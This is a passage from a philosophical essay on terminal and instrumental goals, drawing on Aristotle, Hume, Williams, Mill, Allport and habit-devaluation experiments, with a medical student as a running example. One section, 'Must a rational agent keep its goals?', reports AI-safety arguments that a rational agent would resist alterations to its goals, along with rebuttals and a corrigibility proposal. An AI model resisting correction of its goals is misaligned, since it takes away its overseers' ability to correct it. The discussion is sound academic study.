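In the same chapter he ranks ends by how final they are. People choose wealth and flutes only for the sake of other things. They choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue partly for themselves, since they would want them even if nothing came of them, and partly for the sake of happiness. Nobody chooses happiness for the sake of anything else. He also calls happiness self-sufficient, meaning that by itself it makes a life desirable and lacking in nothing. He does not count it as one good among others, because adding even a small further good would then improve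 on it.

Scholars disagree about what it means to pursue honour or friendship "for the sake of" happiness. In a 1974 lecture, *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, Ackrill defended an inclusive reading, in which happiness is a life made up of all the things worth having for themselves. He compared pursuing them for the sake of happiness to putting for the sake of playing golf, since putting is part of playing golf. On this reading, the student's music and her medicine would both be constitutive means to her happiness.

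On the dominant reading of Aristotle, happiness is one supreme activity. He says the human good is activity in accordance with virtue, and that if there are several virtues, it accords with the best and most complete one. Baker (2019), in *What is 'the best and most perfect virtue'?*, explains that monists, who favour a single supreme good, tend to identify this virtue with *sophia*, the excellence of the theoretical intellect. Inclusivists take it to be virtue as a whole.

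The inclusive reading is a more believable description of the student, because she need not pretend that she plays the cello in order to heal people. But it gives her little guidance, since she can know that music and medicine both belong in a good life and still not know how to divide her evenings. The dominant reading would settle that, but only by treating most of what she loves as secondary. Yudkowsky's utility function has the same limitation as the inclusive reading. It can give one number to a life with several terminal goals, but someone has to decide how much weight each goal gets.

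### Hume and Dewey on the last link

David Hume asked a similar series of questions in an appendix to *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). A man exercises to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful. If someone asks why he hates pain, Hume thought the man could give no reason. He might instead say that he needs health for his work, work for money, and money for pleasure, but it would be absurd to ask why he wants pleasure. Hume agreed with Aristotle that the series can't go on forever. But his two chains both start with exercise and end in different places, one in avoiding pain and the other in pleasure, so his argument doesn't require a single final end.

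Aristotle held that the final goal in a chain makes the earlier ones worth pursuing. Hume makes the weaker claim that people have no more reasons to give once they reach the final goal. The student would probably have none left if her friend asked why she cares whether sick children recover.

Being unable to say why one wants something is nevertheless weak evidence that the goal is terminal. Gregory's shopper has forgotten the recipe but remembers that he needs milk, so he can't say why he needs it. The student may be unable to say why she wants to be a surgeon because the goal is terminal, or because she has forgotten the admiring remark from an uncle that first gave her the idea.

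John Dewey, the American pragmatist, objected to the idea of a fixed final goal. He called goals "ends-in-view", meaning plans that guide what people do next and that people revise as they go. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he used Charles Lamb's comic tale about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, the villagers find they like the taste, and from then on they burn down a house whenever they want pork. Dewey thought the story was absurd because nobody can judge whether an end is worth having without considering what it takes to get it.

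The pork alone doesn't establish this. A villager could value roast pork as highly as before and think it's not worth burning down a house for, just as the sibling in Yudkowsky's example would withhold penicillin if it endangered the Earth. Dewey has a better case when working towards an end changes the end. The student decided to "be a doctor" at seventeen, when she knew medicine from television. On the wards she finds that she dreads operations but can sit for an hour with a confused old man and not notice the time. Her new idea of a good career is a different end, not a better means to the old one, and she could only have found it by pursuing the old one.

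She presumably judged the old end by something else she cared about, such as being of use, which she left alone while she revised the rest. Dewey could accept this, because he denied only that some ends are permanently exempt from revision. His view is therefore compatible with the weak conclusion of the regress argument, which is that at any given moment she wants some things for their own sake, even if they could all be different in ten years.

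### Can reason criticise a terminal goal?

Is Dewey's reader reasoning when she revises an end, or does she just come to want something else? Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason can correct a desire in only two ways. It can show that the desire rests on a false belief, as when someone longs for a fruit that turns out to taste horrible, or it can show that the chosen means won't work. He held that a desire involving neither mistake is not contrary to reason, even if it is a preference for the destruction of the whole world over the scratching of his finger.

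Writers on AI often start from this view. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Hume in support of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. If that is right, a very intelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips would not conclude that its goal is pointless merely by thinking hard.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a problem with tying reasons to desires using the example of a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button would do it. His intention to press the button fits perfectly with his desires, so on a desire-based theory he ought to have it, while on a value-based theory he presumably ought not to. Hume could say that the madman is cruel and dangerous, but not that he has reasoned badly.

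Aristotle can sound like Hume on this question. He wrote that people deliberate about what leads to their ends and not about the ends, and that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. He also wrote that virtue ensures that the goal is correct and practical wisdom ensures that what leads to it is correct. But *Reason in Action in Aristotle* argues that the debate over whether he was a Humean rests on assumptions about the scope of reason that he rejected.

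Bernard Williams gave Hume's view its best-known modern form in *Internal and External Reasons*, reprinted in *Moral Luck* (1981). He argues that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from what already motivates them could motivate them to do it. His example is Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing else he cares about would lead him to enlist. Williams thinks that if the family says Owen still has a reason to enlist, their claim is either false or merely a way of putting pressure on him.

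The parents' case for medicine is stronger if the student wants their approval, because she could then reason from that desire to becoming a doctor. If she didn't care about their approval or anything else medicine offers, Williams would say she had no reason to become a doctor, however sensible the career looked to them.

Williams thought deliberation could do much more than make Hume's two corrections. A person can work out how to fit several desires into one life, decide which of two conflicting desires matters more, or imagine an outcome so vividly that they gain or lose a desire. Christine Korsgaard objected that his argument sets no limit on what reason can achieve. If some principle of reason can move every rational person, every rational person already has the starting point that Williams requires. His theory shows that reasons must be able to motivate, but it doesn't establish which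 considerations can do so.

### Working out what an end consists in

Someone whose ultimate concerns are fixed can still have a lot to think about, because those concerns are usually vague. Aurel Kolnai argued against Aristotle in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962) that people who deliberate in earnest are weighing their ends. A medical student may have to choose between a training post that pays better and one that leaves time for friends. She can't choose by efficiency alone, because she has to decide how much money and friendship matter to her. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* lists Kolnai and Williams as holding that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. On this view, finding out which hospital offers the most surgical training is ordinary reasoning about facts, and the practical question is whether the student wants to be a surgeon.

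In *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975), David Wiggins argued that Aristotle had been misread. He pointed out that Aristotle's Greek phrase for what people deliberate about means roughly "things towards the end", which covers the parts of an end as well as its causes. Someone who wants a satisfying profession, for example, usually has to work out what would count as one for them, given what they can do, rather than how to reach a goal that is already clear.

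Henry Richardson developed this idea into a method in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Specifying an end means adding detail about how, when, where or for whom one will pursue it, so that whatever meets the new description also meets the old one. The student might begin with "help the sick" and specify it as "help the sick as a family doctor in a town with a decent orchestra". If that removes the conflict between music and medicine, she doesn't need a common scale to compare them.

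Almost any end can be specified in many ways, and Richardson's standard for choosing among them is coherence. By this he means that a person's ends should support and explain one another as well as avoid conflict. Working as a family doctor might suit the student's patience and explain why she never liked surgery. If no specification fits, she may revise the end she started with. Richardson thinks people can reason this way even about ends they want for their own sake.

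The method works less well on Hume's harder cases. A madman who wants a war could specify that goal in detail and arrange the rest of his life around it. Coherence gives him a reason to change only if he also cares about something the war would destroy. Most people care about many things, so coherence does constrain them.

Coherence may also leave several equally good answers. Suppose the student could build a worthwhile life as a surgeon or as a cellist, but not both. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) uses cases like this to argue against the theory that a reason for an end is automatically a reason for the means. According to that theory, she would have reason to practise the cello for six hours a day, because a worthwhile musical career requires it, and the same kind of reason to spend those hours on anatomy. But unless she intends to be a cellist, taking one necessary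 step towards it may achieve nothing. At some point she has to settle on an end, and her reasons for choosing means then depend partly on that decision.

### Choosing something to care about

A person without a vocation may want one before knowing what it will be. David Schmidtz, in *Choosing Ends* (1994), called this kind of goal a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery. A person achieves a maieutic end by coming to have other ends. Someone who wants a career to devote herself to has to settle on one and come to care about it, because doing the work without caring about it wouldn't satisfy that want.

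This means that people can reason about which terminal goals to adopt. The student can ask whether medicine would give her enough to live for, as she might ask whether a coat would keep her warm. Once she has settled on medicine, she wants to heal people for its own sake. Her search for a vocation explains why she acquired that goal but is no longer her aim, and if a patient asked why she was helping him, "so as to have a vocation" would be a strange answer. If she says she wants to heal people because she needed a vocation, "because" could introduce either the cause of her goal or its purpose, the same ambiguity as when she said that her parents always expected a doctor in the family.

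On Schmidtz's account, she still starts from a desire, the wish to have something to live for, and Hume could say that she has no reason for that wish. She also can't make herself care about medicine just by deciding that caring would be useful. She can enrol, work on the wards and pay attention, but whether she comes to care is only partly up to her.

In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992), Harry Frankfurt explained why almost anyone would want terminal goals, which he called final ends. He argued that a person without them would have nothing important to do, so action would seem pointless and they would sink into boredom. Final ends are therefore useful because people want them for their own sake. Someone who adopted a cause only to escape boredom, without caring about it, would probably stay bored.

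Frankfurt concluded that people should judge a possible final end by the activity it would demand as well as by the value of achieving it. An excellent end that anyone could reach in an afternoon might do little to fill a life. Curing one rare disease might take forty years of absorbing work, which could make it worth adopting as an end even for someone likely to fail. But a feud can also absorb someone for forty years. Frankfurt's test measures what an end does for the person who has it, so ruling out the feud requires an additional standard.

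Schmidtz and Frankfurt describe people who can see, at least roughly, what they would gain from a new end, but Agnes Callard is interested in people who can't yet see it. One of her main examples in *Aspiration* (2018) is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to learn to value classical music. She doesn't value it properly yet, or she wouldn't need the class. She may promise herself a treat to stay awake during the symphonies, and she knows that this is a poor reason to listen.

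Callard calls such a person's reasons proleptic, meaning they anticipate a value the person has not yet grasped. A proleptic reason includes something that can motivate her now, such as a treat or the wish to resemble a teacher, and also points to the value she hopes to appreciate later. An ambitious person, by contrast, already understands the money or fame they are working for. The medical student might join a hospice team because she admires its consultant and suspects that caring for dying people has a value she can't yet see. If she still worked there only out of admiration five years later, she would think she had failed.

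Williams could fit this case into his theory, since the student already has a motive, her wish to be like the consultant. Callard replies that this wish is only half of her reason, and the other half is her sense that the wish is inadequate. The harder problem is that an aspirant may be wrong. A recruit to a cult can also feel that they grasp its teaching poorly and will understand it better with devotion. The feeling of not yet understanding is the same whether or not there is anything to understand, so the student has to rely on other evidence, such as how the work has changed people who have done it for years.

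### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

If people can acquire terminal goals, they can also give them up. The usual view in AI safety is that a rational agent would resist this. *AGI Safety Literature Review* lists goal preservation among the instrumental goals that many agents would share, because an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions still pursue it. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes the argument in terms of utility functions. An agent that cares only about maximising its utility function will never choose an action that it can foresee would alter that function.

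Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for reasons). The usual view that rationality does require this relies only on means-rationality, because its defenders want it to apply to agents with any goals. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the required means to a goal it has.

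Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job will take two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. She paints on the first day, doesn't press the button, and leaves the wall half finished on the second. According to the timing argument, she is not irrational at any time, because she works towards the goal while she has it and stops only after she has lost it.

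In an online discussion of the paper, a critic answered that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew there wouldn't be one unless she pressed it. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They accept that people normally shouldn't deprive themselves of the means to their ends, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because any failure will come only after the agent has stopped having the goal. The critic replied that means-rationality is about taking the necessary means, not about avoiding failure, and that Marian knowingly declined to take them.

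Part of the disagreement is about which goals an agent should use to judge the future. Suppose Marian gives a painted wall a value of 1 and an unpainted wall 0. If she judges by the goal she has on the first day, pressing the button is worth 1 and not pressing it is worth 0. Suppose instead that she judges each day by what she will want that day, and that without the button she would wake up wanting only to sit in the sun, which she could easily do. Both choices are then worth 1. Another commentator pointed out that an agent of the second kind would have a strong incentive to give itself very easy goals.

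The expected-utility formula belongs to the first type because the agent applies the U it has when it chooses. An agent that fits the formula and cares only about the wall must therefore press the button. Southan answered that the timing argument doesn't rely on the second type either. It requires only that dropping a goal leaves nothing unsatisfied, not that it satisfies anything. Southan also agreed that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and claimed only that abandoning one is not irrational.

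Gregory's wide-scope requirement gives the timing argument some support, because a person can meet it either by wanting the means or by giving up the end. But it matters how they give it up. If Marian reconsiders and decides that the wall looks fine as it is, she no longer wants to paint it, and nobody could accuse her of taking bad means. If she still wants a blue wall and merely foresees that leaving the button alone will make her lose that goal, she fails to take a means to something she wants. On Finlay's account of motivation, it is doubtful whether she really wanted it. One participant in the discussion similarly objected that a goal that doesn't work like a desire is hardly a goal, and Southan agreed that this point needed more work.

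Even if the critics are right about Marian, they have not shown that every agent will protect its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that they are likely to pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad cares about other things too. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires would still be biased towards preserving them. This bias is a tendency across many possible agents, and a particular agent may have desires that outweigh it.

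The medical student faces a milder version of Marian's choice. She wants to be a family doctor, and she has heard that a year in surgery makes gentle people want to become surgeons. If family medicine were all she cared about, she would have a reason to refuse the year. But she also wants to find the work that suits her best, so a change of goal might count as a success.

### Could a mind do without terminal goals?

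John Wentworth and David Lorell's more radical proposal, from 2025, starts from a difference in how people pursue the two kinds of goal. A cook who cares about nothing except baking one chocolate cake won't mind if the oven melts once the cake is done. But the cook will take care not to smash the eggs on the way to buy cocoa powder, because without eggs there will be no cake. An instrumental goal comes with unstated limits, because the agent pursues it alongside other instrumental goals that it doesn't want to spoil.

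The limits become wider when the cook works in a restaurant and wants it to prosper. Nobody knows what tomorrow's customers will order, so the cook avoids wasting any ingredient that might be useful. It helps to put the eggs back in their usual place so other cooks can find them. Almost every dish needs clean plates and empty counters, so the cook tries to leave plenty for the others, while a cook who cared only about one cake might take them all.

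Wentworth and Lorell then ask whether a mind needs a terminal goal at all. They imagine an AI whose highest goals have the same form as instrumental ones. It would try to be predictable to those around it and to avoid obstructing subgoals that are useful for most purposes. They hope such a system would be corrigible, which roughly means that it would let people correct it and not get in their way. The proposal is a research programme, and they have yet to define the form of an instrumental goal mathematically. They suggest training systems to work together on shared tasks to see what happens.

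Aristotle's argument seems to count against a mind like this, since its desires would be empty if it wanted everything for the sake of something else. One reply is that the chains could end in other people's terminal goals, so a clean counter would matter because somebody wants to eat. But the mind would still need a motive of its own for keeping counters clear. If it doesn't do so for the sake of anything further that it wants, then keeping out of other people's way is, by the ordinary definition, its terminal goal. Wentworth and Lorell may have described a mind with an unusually considerate terminal goal, which could still be safer than one that wants only cake.

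Many people live somewhat like this for a while. A graduate with no vocation may save money, stay healthy, collect qualifications and help friends with their plans, assuming these will all be useful for something. Frankfurt would expect such a life to become dull if it went on too long. Schmidtz would see a maieutic end in it, since the graduate is keeping options open in the hope of finding something to use them for.

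## How does a means come to be wanted for its own sake?

A graduate who saves money to keep his options open may find, thirty years later, that he wants the money more than anything it could buy. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), thought such changes were common. He held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and opponents objected that people also want virtue for its own sake. Mill agreed that they do, but answered that virtue starts out as a means to happiness and can later become part of it.

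Mill's clearest example is money. He thought it was originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, since its worth lies in what it will buy. But people come to associate having money with getting what they want, and this can make them want money for itself. Their desire to own it may become stronger than their desire to spend it, and may keep growing while their other desires fade. Mill thought power and fame worked in a similar way, although each also gives some pleasure directly. He didn't regard the process as a defect, because he thought life would offer few sources of happiness without it.

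G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), accused Mill of a "naked and glaring contradiction". Mill had argued that pleasure is the only desirable thing because it is the only thing people desire, and had then admitted that they also desire money and virtue. His defence was that people desire these as parts of happiness. That works if happiness means a life containing the things one cares about, as on the inclusive reading of Aristotle. It is harder to accept if happiness means pleasure, because a banknote is not part of a feeling. Mill could say that the miser really wants the pleasure of owning money, but then a forged bank statement would satisfy him just as well if he believed it, and money would still be only a means. The psychological claim that a means can become an end doesn't depend on this dispute, since it could be true whether or not pleasure is the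 only thing worth having.

Mill also described a second kind of change. Someone with a settled purpose may carry on with it after it has stopped giving any pleasure because, he wrote, people can will from habit what they no longer desire for itself. So the miser may have acquired a new desire for money, or he may keep saving only because he has always saved, and an onlooker might not be able to tell which.

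### Motives that outgrow their origins

Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, made a similar claim about adult motives in general. He argued that they grow out of earlier motives but stop depending on them, much as a tree no longer lives off its seed, and he called this functional autonomy. He was replying to the many psychologists of the time who traced every motive to a few instincts shared by all humans. William McDougall, for instance, explained a collector's love of bric-a-brac, a philanthropist's kindness and a mother's care by the same parental instinct.

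One of Allport's examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea now that he is a wealthy banker. Another is a workman who can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work loses him money. He also describes a student who takes up a subject to please his parents and becomes absorbed in it for life. The same may be happening to the medical student.

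McDougall had already objected to an earlier version of the idea. If practising a means can turn it into a motive, the skills people practise most should motivate them most, but people walk and get dressed thousands of times without acquiring a passion for either. Allport answered that only unfinished skills provide their own motivation. A child learning to walk does it for its own sake, and a new driver is eager to drive, but both lose that eagerness once the skill is automatic. Science, art and love never become automatic, so they can hold someone's interest for a lifetime. Allport's answer fits the workman better than the sailor, whose longing for the sea doesn't look like a wish to complete anything.

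Allport's evidence also covers very different things, and some of it shows that a behaviour outlasted its cause without showing that the animal wanted to perform it. Rats kept performing a habit they had learned for food after they had eaten their fill. In another experiment, a researcher irritated rats' ears with collodion, a sticky liquid. A month after the experiment began, the rats were still making extra cleaning movements, though a microscope showed no irritation. Molluscs that burrow with the tide kept up the rhythm for several days in a laboratory without tides. Allport also lists phobias, which most people who have them would gladly lose.

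His human examples allow another explanation. Perhaps the sailor would have loved the sea whatever had first taken him there, and his job only introduced him to it. In that case, his love of the sea didn't come from the wages he earned there. Money is a better test of Mill's theory because a banknote offers so little to discover and enjoy.

### Does the goal survive notice?

An instrumental desire can outlast the belief it was based on, as Gregory's CoffeeWorld example suggests, so persistence alone doesn't make a goal terminal. A better test is to tell the person that the goal no longer serves its original end. If they accept this and lose interest, the desire was instrumental, and they had forgotten what it was based on or failed to update it. If they still want the goal, and it serves nothing else they want, they want it for its own sake.

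The second condition is easy to overlook. The banker may know that he doesn't need a sailor's wages and still want to go to sea because his office bores him. His desire has outlasted its original purpose, but it may now serve another. Allport's strongest case is a mother who at first looks after an unwanted child because she fears the law and her neighbours' criticism, and perhaps because she hopes he will support her in old age. Years later the child is a criminal who drains her savings, the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, and the law no longer requires her to look after him. She knows all this and stands by him. It's hard to name a further goal that this serves. She may want to avoid the guilt of abandoning him, but she would hardly feel that guilt if she didn't care about him.

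The news also has to leave the miser with real money, most of which he can no longer use. If he learned that his banknotes were forgeries, he would probably lose interest in them, but so would a collector who learned that Lincoln's pen was a fake. It would be more revealing to tell the miser that he has a month to live and nobody to leave the money to. If he went on counting and guarding his notes with this in mind, Mill's description of him would look right.

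A goal may also survive in a weaker form, as the medical student's wish for a top mark did after the hospitals announced their lottery. The drop does not show that she never wanted the mark for its own sake. But what survives must be a desire, and a habit can continue without one, as when someone notices that he is biting his nails, wishes he weren't, and carries on.

### Three mechanisms

*A structural model of intrinsic motivation* (Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues, 2018) gives a modern account of the association Mill had in mind. Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when a person experiences an activity as its own end. The paper explains this experience as fusion, in which the person stops perceiving the activity and its goal as separate. Fusion comes in degrees, so an activity can be more or less intrinsically motivated.

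Kruglanski and colleagues name four conditions that lead to fusion. Suppose the medical student takes up running to clear her head.

- Repeated pairing: she has run many times, and it has usually cleared her head.
- Uniqueness: nothing else clears her head as well, and she doesn't run for any other purpose.
- Similarity: an easy run along a quiet river feels rather like the calm she is looking for.
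- Immediacy: her head clears while she is running, not a month later.

After a while she may just think of herself as going for a run. Revising for her exam meets the conditions less well, because the job it should lead to is more than a year away, and she also revises for her parents' sake and for her classmates' good opinion.

Delay matters in ordinary life too. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time Culture and Goal Domains* examines a lack of intrinsic motivation as one reason many people have given up their New Year's resolutions by mid-February. It defines people as intrinsically motivated when they can't separate the benefits of a pursuit from the pursuit itself, either in their minds or in time. For example, someone who exercises only to be healthier in ten years gets little benefit in the first six weeks.

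An activity can be intrinsically motivated in this sense without being a terminal goal. *The Structure of Intrinsic Motivation* (Fishbach and Woolley, 2022) describes an employee so immersed in pursuing a bonus that she probably experiences her work as an end in itself. If the company cancels the bonus and she stops caring about the work, she had wanted it for the money even while it felt like an end. The student's running is harder to classify. If she gave it up because it stopped clearing her head, it might have been a means all along, or she might have wanted a calm kind of running she could no longer have. In the second case, the running was a constitutive means, like the slow movement of the sonata.

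The second mechanism is stored value. An animal, or a program, can avoid working out what an action will lead to by keeping a number for how well the action has turned out so far. After each attempt it moves the number part of the way towards the latest result:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here reward is how good the result was in itself, and α sets how fast the learner adjusts. Suppose a food pellet is worth 1 to a rat, α is 0.5, and pressing a lever starts with a value of 0. If each press brings a pellet, the stored value of pressing is 0.5 after one press, 0.75 after two, and 0.875 after three. An experimenter then makes the rat ill after it eats the pellets, so that a pellet is now worth 0. The stored value of pressing remains 0.875, because the rat hasn't pressed the lever since. A rat that worked out the value afresh, from what pressing brings and what that is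 now worth, would arrive at 0. Researchers call updating a stored value model-free learning, and working the value out afresh model-based learning.

Stored value is a precise version of Yudkowsky's cached value, and it shows why a means can look like an end. But in this model the lever itself never gives any reward. Its value came entirely from pellets and will fall if the rat keeps pressing and gets nothing it wants. Until then, a program of this kind has an outdated estimate rather than a new terminal goal. To explain how the lever could become an end, the model would need a further step in which learning changes the reward itself.

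The third mechanism, habit, needs no stored value. On the usual theory, repetition in a stable setting links a cue directly to a response. The rat sees the lever and presses it without representing the pellet or how good pressing has been. Habits save time and effort, and they usually do no harm while the setting stays the same. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes a field experiment in which people who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat stale popcorn there. In a meeting room, the strength of their habit made no such difference. If they had wanted stale popcorn for its own sake, the room should hardly have mattered.

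### Working for points

Money is one example of a medium, which *Medium Maximization* (Hsee et al., 2003) defines as a token that people receive for their effort and can trade for something they want. The token is worth nothing in itself. In one experiment, students chose between six minutes of work for a gallon of vanilla ice cream and seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. Other students had the same choice, but the shorter task earned 60 points, which they could exchange for vanilla, and the longer one earned 100, which they could exchange for pistachio. The points had no other use, but students who earned them were more likely to choose the longer task than students who were offered the ice cream directly.

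The students with points behaved as if a higher score were worth an extra minute of work, regardless of what they could exchange it for. Hsee and colleagues attribute such results to three illusions. A medium can make one option look better than another when it isn't, as when a hundred points look much better than sixty even to someone who likes vanilla at least as much as pistachio. It can also make an uncertain reward look certain, or make extra effort seem to bring steady gains when the real benefit is levelling off.

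If these are illusions, they should weaken once people recognise them. An experimenter could remind the students that the points would be worthless after the exchange, ask which flavour they preferred, and let them choose again. Anyone who then switched to vanilla had let the points stand in for ice cream without wanting points for their own sake. Someone who still wanted the higher score might enjoy scoring highly, as people do in games. Both would have made the same original choice, so that choice is weak evidence that the points had become a terminal goal. The same question arises when a metric displaces the value behind it.

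Hsee and other colleagues later studied overearning, in which people work for more of something than they can use. In one experiment, people could listen to pleasant music or interrupt it with an unpleasant noise to earn chocolates, which they could eat there but not take home. Many earned more than they ate, though the surplus was of no use to them. They may have wanted the earning for its own sake, but they may also have misjudged how much they would want to eat, or kept working without asking whether they had enough. Researchers could test this by stopping people once they had enough, telling them so, and seeing whether they went back to the noise. Those who did, and who weren't just competing or passing the time, would probably want the earning itself.

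### When the reward is spoiled

Animal researchers have a more direct way to separate a means from its end. In Adams and Dickinson's outcome-devaluation test, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive away from the lever, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and count its presses. They give it no food at this point, because otherwise it could learn during the test that pressing no longer brings anything good.

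After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food they no longer want, which suggests that they know what the lever brings and care about it. After extensive training, they keep pressing. Researchers take this as the mark of a habit, as de Wit and colleagues explain. It doesn't show that the rat now presses for the sake of pressing, because the rat has never experienced the lever producing the unwanted food, and nobody can remind it of the connection. An experimenter could come closer to the test of notice by letting the rat press and receive that food. If it soon stopped, pressing wasn't an end for it.

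People are better subjects for the test because they can listen to an explanation. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported the first evidence that overtraining could produce habits in people. They trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, some for one day and some for three, and then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, those trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days kept pressing as before.

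De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in five experiments and failed each time. In the first, 74 students learned to avoid electric shocks to either wrist by pressing a foot pedal. Some had two practice trials for each signal, and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students it would receive no more shocks. Avoidance responses fell by 74% on that side and by 2% on the other, and the extra practice made no significant difference to this pattern. In the second experiment, which used unpleasant noises, participants had as many as 96 practice trials for each signal, and those who practised most adjusted about as well as those who practised least. In a third, 43 people earned pictures of coins, some of which then lost their value in a pretend stock market crash. They were no more likely to keep responding for worthless coins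 after 160 repetitions than after 32.

The last two experiments copied Tricomi's procedure closely. In New York, people with one day of training pressed the keys about 1,900 times on average, and people with three days about 8,600 times. After eating their fill of one snack, the first group slowed their pressing for it by 0.24 presses a second and the second group by 0.40. In Amsterdam the groups averaged about 2,100 and 11,400 presses, and again both cut back on the snack they had tired of. De Wit and colleagues caution that longer training might still have produced habits. They cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit (range 18 to 254).

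Most participants in these experiments knew that the reward had lost its value, and most of them pressed less for it. Thousands of presses had not led them to value pressing for its own sake. Some people kept pressing, possibly out of habit, because they misunderstood, or because they still wanted the reward.

### Habits or unfinished business?

Two later attempts to repeat Tricomi's result also found no effect of extra training. Pool and colleagues ran theirs at several sites, and Gera and colleagues scanned participants' brains, as Tricomi had. But both groups noticed that most of their participants hardly changed their behaviour after eating their fill, even after only one day of training. They concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that more training makes no difference.

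In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that these participants still wanted the food. Someone who is full now may want a snack for later, and participants don't have to eat what they earn. Similarly, smokers had kept working for cigarettes after smoking as much as they wanted, because they knew they would soon want more.

To rule this out, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with diamonds and gold bars that added to a cash payment. After one or three days of training, they told the 107 participants that one of the two would now reduce their money. Most people then responded much less for it, and a higher proportion did so after three days of training (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55). Most of the others also cut back, but by less. People who still rated the devalued reward as pleasant tended to change their behaviour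 least. The correlation was modest (0.32), but the team found weaker correlations of the same kind (0.20 and 0.28) when they reanalysed the data from Pool and from Gera.

This matters for the test of surviving notice. If a person notices the change but keeps working for a snack because she wants to eat it tomorrow, her action still serves an end, so her persistence shows neither a habit nor a new terminal goal. An experimenter therefore has to check, for each person, that the old reason is gone.

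Other methods have done little better at producing habits in people by repetition. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) used the other standard test, in which responding begins to prevent the reward, and also failed to detect habits. In *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, repetition made people feel that they were responding more automatically, but it didn't increase habitual responding. According to the same paper, the effect of overtraining on animals doesn't always replicate either.

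Habits do appear when people have no time to think. Hardwick and colleagues taught participants to match four cues with responses, over either one session or four days, and then changed the correct response for two of the cues. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues report that the people with more practice made more habitual errors, but only when they had to respond very quickly. With a little longer to prepare, they did as well as those with less practice. Luque and colleagues similarly found that after a reward lost its value, practised people were slower to give the right response, but only under time pressure.

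These results suggest that people do form habits, but usually override them once they notice that a habit is unhelpful and have a moment to act. A habit that a brief pause can override fails the test of persisting after the person notices it. For example, a student who starts walking to the library on the first morning of the holidays, and turns back when she realises, doesn't have a terminal goal of going to the library.

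These experiments are poor evidence against Mill and Allport. They lasted a few days at most and used keys, pedals and tokens, which offer little to care about. The mother in Allport's example looked after her child for decades, and his workman had a craft he could always improve. The best evidence that a means can become a terminal goal still comes from lives like theirs, but it consists of accounts given afterwards, so it is hard to know what the person wanted at the start.

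### Subgoals that outlast their goals

*Terminal Value*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's AI safety wiki, describes the same pattern in evolution. Survival, friendship, status, love and curiosity helped our ancestors to leave descendants. People now want these things for their own sake, not to spread their genes. The entry calls this "subgoal stomp", meaning that a subgoal has replaced the goal it served.

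The analogy is useful because it shows that a process can favour one thing and produce creatures that want another. But natural selection doesn't want anything, and no ancestor took up friendship as a means of having descendants and then forgot why. Friendship helped spread people's genes, and they wanted it without needing to know that. If someone learns that her friendships will do nothing for her genes and still values them as much as before, her desire has not changed from instrumental to terminal, because she never based it on a belief about genes.

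A subgoal can outlast its original purpose, much as an office within an organisation can. A charity might set up a fundraising office to pay for research into a disease. If researchers find a cure, the fundraisers might look for another disease to raise money for, because they have skills, contacts and salaries to protect. A person who pursues a subgoal for years also builds routines and friendships around it, which can make it hard to give up. But the fundraisers have interests of their own and can argue for keeping their jobs. A subgoal has no interests apart from the person's, so something in the person has to sustain it, such as enjoyment, habit or a new use for it.

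Both analogies also make the change look more regular than it is. Many people work at a job for forty years and only ever want it for the pay. Some people love an instrument the first time they play it, before it has served any purpose. The medical student has spent hundreds of hours on revision, but she may stop after her last examination and not miss it. She may care far more about the confused old man on the ward, whom she first met because she was scheduled to work there.

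## How do people take on goals from what others do and expect?

The student met the old man because of a rota, but she was at the hospital partly because her parents expected her to become a doctor. An expectation like theirs can lead to a goal in at least three ways, and she might revise for the same exam in all three cases.

A woman whose parents expect her to become a doctor may pursue medicine as a means to something else, such as winning their praise or avoiding their reproaches. She may instead treat the expectation as evidence. Her parents have watched her for over twenty years, so if they think she would make a good doctor, she has some reason to believe the work is worth doing and would suit her. Or she may have adopted the goal as an end, so that she now wants to heal people whatever her parents think.

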